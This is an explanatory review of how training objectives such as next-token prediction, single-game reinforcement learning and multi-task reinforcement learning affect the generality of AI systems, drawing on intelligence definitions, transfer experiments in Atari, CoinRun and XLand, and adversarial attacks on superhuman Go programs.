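# Which training objectives select for general intelligence and which do not

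## What does it mean for a training objective to select for general intelligence?

Machine-learning systems acquire their abilities through training, an automatic process that adjusts a system step by step to improve a number called the training objective. This number may be the reward for winning a game, or the error a model makes when it predicts the next word of a text. Some objectives have produced systems that excel at one thing and can do nothing else, while others have produced systems that translate, write programs and answer questions about law, much of it without separate training for each task.

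In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from a single simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this account, the intelligence comes from both the objective (prediction) and the data, and much of the difficulty of the subject is working out how much each contributes.

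### How training selects

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. At the start the weights are random and the output is noise. Training then repeats a short cycle. A program feeds the network some inputs and uses the objective to measure how bad the outputs are; this measure is the loss. For every weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. These slopes together form the gradient. The program moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again with new inputs:

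new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

*tufazip* (He, 2026), a project on compressing Wikipedia, gives the usual loss for a language model as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or a piece of one) that came next. If a model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of one in eight, the loss is 3 bits when "Paris" comes next. Raising that probability to one in four lowers the loss to 2 bits. Added up over a text, the loss equals the number of bits an ideal compressor would need to store the text using the model's predictions. Pachocki therefore treats "predictor" and "compressor" as the same thing.

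Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system with rewards rather than correct answers. The system acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that preceded a better-than-usual reward more probable.

No one specifies in either cycle how the network should compute its output. Training strengthens whatever internal mechanisms improve the score, whether or not a developer intended them. If a model can predict text full of sums better by adding than by memorising, and a path of small improvements leads to adding, training will tend to produce a model that adds. This is what it means for an objective to "select" for an ability. The word comes from biology, but the parallel is loose because gradient training adjusts one network instead of breeding from a population.

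A training objective selects only for abilities that affect the score. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes an environment with intricate structure where the reward is at its maximum whatever the agent does. Every strategy is optimal, including doing nothing, so training on that reward would not teach the agent the structure.

A program can also score perfectly in training and still generalise poorly. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives an example with labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels a new point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the two training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the new point right. Because both programs have the same training score, something else has to favour the one that generalises, such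 as more varied data on which the short rule fails, or a bias in the learning procedure.

### The objectives and what surrounds them

Five families of objective account for most of the evidence on breadth.

| Objective | What improves the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in one environment | Success at a single game or task | AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learns chess from the results of games against itself |
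| Reward over many tasks | Success across a collection of games or tasks | One agent plays dozens of video games and receives each game's points as reward |
| Next-token prediction | A high probability for the token that comes next | A language model reads web pages and predicts each word from the words before it |
| Self-supervised vision | Filling in or matching parts of images, without human labels | A network sees a photograph with most of it covered and reconstructs the hidden parts |
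| RL on a pretrained language model | Answers that a checking program or a judge approves | A language model attempts a maths problem and a program marks the final answer |

The objective is easy to confuse with the data, the architecture, and scale. The data, or for an agent the environment, is what the system encounters during training. The architecture is the network's wiring plan, such as the Transformer design behind most current language models. Scale is the number of weights and the amount of data and computation. Two systems can share some of these factors and still differ greatly. He's compressor is a Transformer with 163 million weights that learns by next-token prediction, so it has the same objective and basic architecture as the large chatbots, but what it does is compress one billion bytes of Wikipedia into about 105 million. AlphaZero and a chatbot differ in all four factors,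 so comparing them cannot show which factor produced the chatbot's breadth.

Chollet distinguishes the "intelligent system", which for a neural network is the procedure that builds and trains it, from the "skill program", which is the finished network. The procedure can be general while the network is narrow. AlphaZero's procedure, for example, works for several board games, but each run produces a network that plays only one. The distinction is less clear for language models, because they can pick up a task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed (in-context learning). This makes the finished network something of a learning procedure too. People who call reinforcement learning "general" may mean either the procedure or the network.

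### Definitions of generality

Legg and Hutter reviewed dozens of definitions and distilled them into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

π is the agent, a rule that chooses its next action from the history of its observations, actions and rewards. μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe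 counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure. It gets a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because that agent can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

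Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because no program can calculate K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats it as a theoretical definition, unsuited to testing real agents directly, and offers a workable substitute. The measure also doesn't depend on how an agent became competent, so knowledge that a programmer typed in counts as much as knowledge the agent worked out.

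That indifference is Chollet's main complaint about skill-based measures. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, he argues, developers can buy any level of skill at a task without any gain in the ability to generalise. He defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In outline:

intelligence = average over tasks and training histories of: value of the task × required skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

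Chollet measures the last three quantities by program length. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that someone would still have to write if they already had the initial system and the shortest program that is perfect on the training situations. In the example of the labelled points, it reflects how much has to be written to turn "true if above zero" into a program that also handles −0.1. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts. Experience is the new, relevant information that the system receives during training. If two systems reach the same skill from the same priors, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

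Chollet also denies that any absolute scale exists. He holds that generality is always relative to a scope, and he proposes the tasks that matter to humans as that scope. The two definitions can rate a language model trained on trillions of words differently. Legg and Hutter's sum counts whatever breadth the finished model has, while Chollet's formula puts the relevant part of the training text in the denominator.

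A statistical approach needs no prior theory of what intelligence is. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single factor, g, to explain this. Researchers now run the same analysis on language models' benchmark scores to estimate how much of the variation a single number per model could explain. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports 65.6% across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

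The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, turns this regularity into a measuring instrument. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Single benchmarks wear out as models approach full marks, so no one test can compare an old model with a new one. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, resembles the one that educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

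expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

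Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power, and includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no upper limit. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low value even if they are very good in their own field. In its table, DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model, has a value of 96, while Yi-34B, a general model of similar size from the same month, has 117.

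### How researchers measure transfer

A high index value shows that a model is good at many things, but not that training on one thing made it better at another, which is called transfer. Researchers have four common ways of testing for transfer. A zero-shot test gives the system a task with no training on it and no examples. A few-shot test puts a few worked examples in the input without changing the weights. Fine-tuning continues training on data from the new task. The fourth method freezes the network and trains only a small classifier on top. For example, a researcher might pass a thousand labelled bird photographs through a frozen network, record the internal numbers each one produces, and fit a simple rule that predicts the species from those numbers.

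Fine-tuning and the added classifier both involve new learning, so they need a control, normally the same network with random starting weights and the same new data. The difference between the two results measures the transfer. Without the control, a good score may only mean that the new task was easy.

These tests can rank the same systems differently. A network trained only to reconstruct photographs cannot produce the word "sparrow", so it will fail a zero-shot naming test. Its internal representations may still separate sparrows from finches well enough for a small classifier to succeed, although a classifier can also pick up information that the network itself never uses. A base language model may respond to a bare question with more questions, as in an exam paper, then answer correctly once three examples have made the format clear. With enough fine-tuning data, a poor starting network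 can perform as well as a good one, which hides a difference that would have been visible with only ten examples. Zero-shot results for models trained on the web are also harder to interpret, because outsiders seldom know whether the task, or something close to it, was in the training data.

Legg and Hutter trace part of this to an old ambiguity in the idea of intelligence, which is whether an agent must handle a new task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. They regard immediate success at a hard problem as a matter of experience, and point out that an agent may succeed eventually just by trying a vast number of solutions. On that view, the most informative tests are in between, and measure how much a system can do with a little new information. Someone who wants a tool that handles new tasks immediately will reasonably prefer the zero-shot score.

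### Is generality one quantity?

Several researchers doubt that general intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues that even human intelligence is specialised. It claims that evolution fitted people for the tasks that survival required, and that people overlook their failures at other tasks. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest human chess player, but he plays far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. On the paper's account, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

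Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, in that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their reply is sound against the claim that humans are general without qualification, but it does little against the claim that one system is broader than another. They would replace generality with the speed of adapting to new tasks and the range of tasks a system can learn, which is close to what Chollet proposed to measure.

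Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to the scale itself. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no list or weighting is uniquely correct. One scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible scheme would give something very different. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things but prone in others to errors few people would make. A good IQ test result is therefore weak evidence of a machine's other abilities, even if the two go together in humans.

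The usual reply is that an arbitrary weighting does the most harm when abilities are weakly correlated, and in language models they have mostly been strongly correlated. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same category and 0.68 between tests of different categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found positive correlations in all 28 pairings of eight benchmarks, with an average of 0.82. If models rank in nearly the same order on every test, most reasonable weightings will also produce that order.

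The correlations are real, but part of their strength comes from how the samples are built. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample that spans a long period will show high correlations regardless of what the abilities have in common. Krakauer adds that the models learn from overlapping text and that laboratories tune them to known benchmarks. The correlations may also be weakening. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, the first factor accounts for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, though the later group contains only four models, too few to be conclusive. Not all analyses find a single factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) found three, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

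Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why a single factor might dominate benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers invest in each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The analysis finds one component that explains about half the variance and a weaker second one that is high in models that are good at operating computers but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on the second component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and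 the gains did not carry over to advanced mathematics.

All these samples consist of language models, most of them with similar pretraining. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that a correlation between IQ test results within one species need not hold outside it. Similarly, we can't infer from these figures that a strong Go program would write good prose. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also grant that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and comparing objectives requires only judgments of this kind. If one system outperforms another on nearly every task that neither met in training, any sensible weighting of the tasks ranks it higher. If the results are mixed, it is more honest to report them task by task. Deciding between the deep and the contingent world requires experiments rather than a table of scores. These experiments would change what a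 system trains on or the objective it trains with, keep the rest fixed, and measure performance on tasks outside the training.

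## How far do skills carry over when an agent is trained on one game?

In a game, a researcher can change one rule, colour or level, keep everything else the same, and see how much of an agent's skill carries over. Agents trained on the reward of a single game are therefore a good place to start looking for transfer. AlphaZero is the best known of these agents.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero starts with random weights and the rules of one game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it produces its own training data by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for every possible move (p) and an estimate of the final result (v), where −1 is a loss and +1 a win. The program then repeats a loop:

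1. Before each move, it searches. It follows many possible continuations from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability, that lead to positions with a high estimated value, and that it has seldom tried so far. How often the search visits each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's first guess because they take later moves into account.
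2. It picks a move using π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1.
3. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The updated network plays the next games.

The loss for each position is:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second, a sum over all moves a, penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third keeps the weights θ small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 60% of its visits on that move. Training raises the network's probability towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

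AlphaZero used this procedure to master chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100-game matches, it scored 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against the chess program Stockfish, and 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against the shogi program Elmo. In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

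But they trained a separate network for each game, from random weights. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with a general learning architecture, but says that strict transfer did not occur, since a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. This is partly because each game has its own encoding of the board and the moves, so a chess network has no output that means "place a stone here". A more informative test changes the game slightly while keeping the inputs and controls the same.

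### Altered Atari games

Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s have been the standard test for reinforcement learning for over a decade. An agent sees the screen, chooses joystick moves and receives the game's points as reward. Researchers usually train and test it on the same game, so its score cannot show whether it learned the game in general or only that exact version.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed values in the console's memory to produce altered versions of games, most of them easier than the originals. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the cars stand still, and in one version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and their coconuts are gone. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and got no practice on the altered versions. For comparison, about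 130 people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both versions.

People improved on 13 of 15 altered games and got worse on the other two, most clearly on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. The agents' scores fell on most of the 15, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10. The researchers had picked these versions partly because most agents did badly on them, so random changes would cause such large drops less often. On a wider set of versions covering 17 games, every type of agent still lost a significant amount of performance, although IMPALA's average stayed above the human level.

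Agents trained on Pong learn to rely on the computer opponent's paddle, and play worse when researchers hide it or change how it moves. The opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Maps of the pixels that influence an agent highlight the ball and both paddles, which would suggest that the agent had learned the game properly.

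In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on 15 Atari games that they had rewritten from scratch. Agents again lost performance under most changes, including simplifications and swapped graphics that left the gameplay unchanged. This helps rule out the possibility that the earlier result came from altering the console's memory, but the check is not fully independent because several researchers worked on both studies. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score doesn't always mean the agent had learned a shortcut.

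### How many levels does an agent need?

The altered games show that skills can fail to carry over. Two older OpenAI studies tested how much variety in training would fix this. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically endless. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on a new level every time, with the same total amount of practice, then tested them on levels none of them had seen.

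| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 84.0% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

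After training on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The larger network closed most of the gap by 8,000 levels, while the smaller one still had a gap of nearly two percentage points at 16,000. The number of levels needed to close the gap also depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones, and closing the gap completely took between 64,000 and 128,000 mazes.

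*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, much as they do in Atari. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

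*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) suggests that some reported generalization gaps are hard to interpret. Keshari compared a player that presses buttons at random with agents trained on 200 levels of eight Procgen games, for less time than the benchmark recommends. On new levels, the agents clearly beat random play in five of the eight games. In Heist, they averaged 2.9, against 3.2 for random play. Longer training raised the Heist score on the training levels to 6.9, about twice the random score there, but the score on new levels did not change.

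An agent's score on new levels also depends on how it chooses its actions. In Miner, agents scored 5.9 when they drew actions from their learned probabilities and 0.6 when they always took the most probable action, while random play scored 1.2. A single figure for the gap can therefore mislead unless researchers also report how the agent chose its actions and the score for random play.

Enough variety in the training levels produces a skill that works on new levels, but those levels still come from the same game. For example, an agent that solves 98% of unseen CoinRun levels has only had to run, jump and avoid obstacles.

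### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent, so it should exploit any weakness and might provide the variety that a fixed game lacks. Go has been the best test of this idea. KataGo, an open-source program that learns much as AlphaZero does, plays far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network while it searched for moves, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

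The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This weakness is much broader than one that depends on an obscure sequence of moves, which a determined search might find in any program for a game as complex as Go. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, lists 14 wins for Pelrine in 15 games against a top KataGo bot and 6 wins in 9 against another program, Leela Zero. Pelrine also won after giving the KataGo bot a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage.

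KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and trained new attackers against each in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the results below, the defended program searched about 65,500 positions per move.

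| Defence | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|
| More ring positions in KataGo's own training (network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then training KataGo against it | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, to test whether convolution caused the weakness. Convolutional networks build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so they might judge whether a group of stones is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a more likely cause, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

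The defences made attacks harder to mount, and the two that trained KataGo on ring attacks worked well against those it had practised against. But slightly different rings beat the program again, even with differences that hardly matter to a human defender. A person can explain the danger to a novice in a few minutes. The programs had evidently learned to judge groups in a way that works on the shapes common in self-play, without learning the general concept of when a group is safe. These results date from 2022 to 2024 and apply to the networks of that time.

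In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) found a similar gap in simpler games, where a solver can check moves. They trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and on Chomp, in which players take bites out of a rectangular grid and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. In Connect Four, 79% of the agents' moves were optimal, but none of 60 games was free of mistakes. In Chomp, the agents played perfectly in sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, but on a 10×11 board only 47% of the moves the solver could grade were optimal.

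Square boards have a simple winning strategy, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirror the opponent's moves. Other rectangular boards have no such shortcut. When Kong and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded the solver's moves, the agents played all 60 games on the 10×11 board without a mistake. The network could therefore learn perfect play from the usual starting position, but training with the standard objective had not produced it. From randomly chosen positions, only 83% of the network's moves were optimal even with the added term, so it had probably not learned a rule that covers the whole game.

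### Why a fixed world favours local features

An agent trained in a fixed world can earn the highest reward by using a feature that works only there. A Pong agent can track the ball, which works in every version of the game, or the opponent's paddle, which works only if the opponent follows the ball. Both earn nearly the same reward in the original game, so training does little to favour tracking the ball. The network may come to rely on whichever feature it learns first or more easily.

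More practice in the same game does not make skills carry over to others. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero trained on about 44 million games of chess. A simulator can supply as many games as a developer can pay for, so an agent can score very high using features that take enormous practice to refine and are useless elsewhere. Such skill counts for little under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which divides by experience.

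The CoinRun agents trained on unlimited levels show that unlimited practice does not in itself harm generalisation. Skills carry over better when new experience can reveal that a feature the agent relies on worked only in earlier levels. An agent that attempts the same 100 levels a million times still sees only 100 layouts, and its network can do well by memorising them. With thousands of layouts, memorising becomes harder and a general way of jumping over obstacles works better.

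But varying the levels helps only with the features that vary. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so adding levels cannot distinguish an agent that looks for the coin from one that simply heads right. Blüml and colleagues also argue that randomly generated levels do not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal.

Self-play in Go mostly produces the positions that two copies of the same player tend to reach, even though Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions and a program will hardly ever play the same game twice. If neither copy sets out to build and attack large rings, a program loses almost no reward by misjudging them. Tseng and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though their experiments do not isolate the cause. The evidence from CoinRun is stronger because the researchers varied the number of levels and kept the game, the algorithm and the amount of practice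 the same.

### What game-playing networks do learn

These networks contain more than shortcuts. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, and still won, so its network must be very good at picking out the moves worth examining. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activations, even though it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted chess concepts that do not appear in human games, and four of the world's top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated them.

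Some networks also look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong AlphaZero-style program, takes future moves into account in some positions even without search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced this up to seven moves ahead and found that the network considers several lines of play. The behaviour depends heavily on the position, however, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences for certain moves can override it.

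The most direct evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had been given no model of the game or search procedure. They found plans in its internal activations and watched them form. When they altered a plan, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly, which shows that the agent uses the plans. The agent also did better with extra time to compute before acting, and its method resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once.

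These findings show that reward in one game can produce sophisticated internal mechanisms for playing that game, as one would expect if those mechanisms help to win. The chess concepts describe arrangements of chess pieces, and the Sokoban plans describe where boxes will go. Training would not have penalised a planner that worked only with boxes and walls. A network can also plan several moves ahead and still misjudge the positions it reaches, as KataGo does with rings even after searching millions of positions.

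Most of the tests here are zero-shot, though, so they could miss weaker forms of transfer. For example, part of the Sokoban agent's planning mechanism might help it learn another puzzle faster, which researchers could check with a fine-tuning test. Training one agent on many games at once would put more direct pressure on it to develop reusable mechanisms.

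## Does reinforcement learning on many tasks produce a general agent?

An agent that learns many tasks at once has a broader objective than one that learns a single game. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as an average:

maximise, over policies π: average over (e, g) of [ Σ r_g(s_t, a_t), summed over every step t ]

The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, e is an environment, such as a particular kitchen, and g is a task in it. The reward that task g gives for action a_t in state s_t is r_g. A trick that works in only one environment adds little to the average reward across environments, so training should favour mechanisms that many tasks can share, unless the network is large enough to store a separate trick for each. In early experiments, one network trained on many games usually played them worse than separate networks each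 trained on one game.

### Why one network struggled with many games

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, started from IMPALA, an agent trained on 57 Atari games at once. Its median score was 59.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. Agents trained on only one game each had already reached human level.

One cause was the size of the rewards. The more points a game gives, the larger the changes it makes to the network's weights, so high-scoring games dominate training. Researchers had often dealt with this by limiting every reward to between −1 and 1. But then the agent learns to score often instead of scoring highly, and games with frequent rewards still outweigh games with rare ones. Hessel and colleagues instead kept a running mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the returns, or total rewards,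 in each game:

normalised return = (return − μ) ÷ σ

Suppose returns in one game have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, and returns in another have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. After normalisation, a return of 1,200 in the first and 12 in the second both count as +1. Normalising returns this way raised the median score to 110.7%. The difference was larger with the original, unlimited rewards, where the median was 0.3% without normalisation and 107.0% with it. Much of the early failure therefore came from the games' scoring systems rather than from any deep conflict between the games.

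Tasks can also pull the weights in different directions. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two tasks' gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so that a step that helps one task harms the other. Its remedy removes the harmful part of each gradient:

new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ ÷ ‖g₂‖²) × g₂

If g₁ is (1, 0) and g₂ is (−1, 1), the new g₁ is (0.5, 0.5). This is at right angles to g₂, so a small step along it still helps the first task and leaves the second roughly unchanged. *Distral* (2017) instead gave each task its own policy, alongside a shared policy that captures what the tasks have in common.

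Larger networks have since made such remedies less necessary. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, found that a plain network did as well as or better than three specialised designs on sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks, once they had widened it to the same number of weights. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, found that gradients conflict less often as networks grow. Their single-task agents stopped improving with size at around 64 million weights, but their multi-task agents were still improving beyond 250 million. On 20 tasks for a simulated humanoid, one multi-task agent matched the best single-task agents with a fortieth of the weight updates.

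These scores mostly come from the tasks the agents trained on, and a network that does 50 familiar tasks well may have just learned 50 separate skills. Nauman and colleagues also tested transfer. They trained agents on three, six or nine humanoid tasks, then continued training on three new ones. Agents that had started with more tasks did better on the new ones, as did larger agents. In another test, a network had learned to manipulate objects of 85 shapes with a simulated hand, using an embedding (a short list of numbers) to identify each task. The researchers froze the network and used 300 steps of experience to choose the best existing embedding for each of 29 new objects. The hand succeeded more than 90% of the time. The body and controls stayed the same within each test, so the results show transfer between closely related tasks.

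### XLand and its task generator

A program can generate far more tasks than a fixed list contains. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world from DeepMind. Each task combines a landscape with objects, a goal for each player, and the other players' policies. Goals are logical combinations of simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay out of sight. An agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is true. The system can express more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

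Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything. Before using a task, the training program therefore tries it ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It keeps the task only if:

1. the agent rarely gets a high score,
2. the agent reliably beats the random player, and
3. the random player does badly.

The thresholds for these tests also change. Several agents train in parallel, and when one is clearly better than another, a copy of the better agent, with slightly altered thresholds, replaces the weaker one. The researchers trained five generations this way. Each new generation learned partly by imitating the best agent from the previous generation.

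The first two generations also earned a different reward for repeatedly making a goal true and then false again, which encouraged them to explore. Without this reward or the selection of tasks, early agents learned nothing useful. In a later experiment, after the researchers had removed two other components, removing task selection as well cut the remaining performance by about 65%. Rewarding an agent across a vast range of tasks was therefore not enough, because the agent also needed tasks that it was just able to learn from.

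By the end, the agent had trained on about 700,000 games. Stooke and colleagues tested it on 1,678 new combinations of landscape and game, each with seven sets of other players, making 11,746 tasks. It earned some reward in 95% of them, and the researchers judged the rest impossible even for a human. This is a weak test, because a task counted if the agent earned reward on just one of 900 steps. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference score set by the best mixture of existing agents, which does not mean that it played perfectly.

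### How fast AdA adapts

The XLand agent had to handle each new task on its first attempt. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained its successor, AdA, to improve over several attempts. They added rules that change objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The environment can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. Some rules lead to a dead end by destroying an object the agent needs.

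AdA trained on episodes of one to six attempts at the same task. The world resets after each attempt, but the agent's memory does not. Because rewards from later attempts also count, the agent can increase its total reward by using an early attempt to find out how the rules work. After training, AdA improves within an episode only through this memory. This is in-context learning, as in language models, but AdA acquired it through training on reward.

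The tasks came from a pool of 25 billion. The more successful of two selection methods kept an archive of tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible score, and drew training tasks from it. Agents that trained this way did much better than agents that trained on random tasks. Agents with access to all 25 billion tasks also scored higher on new tasks than agents limited to 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks.

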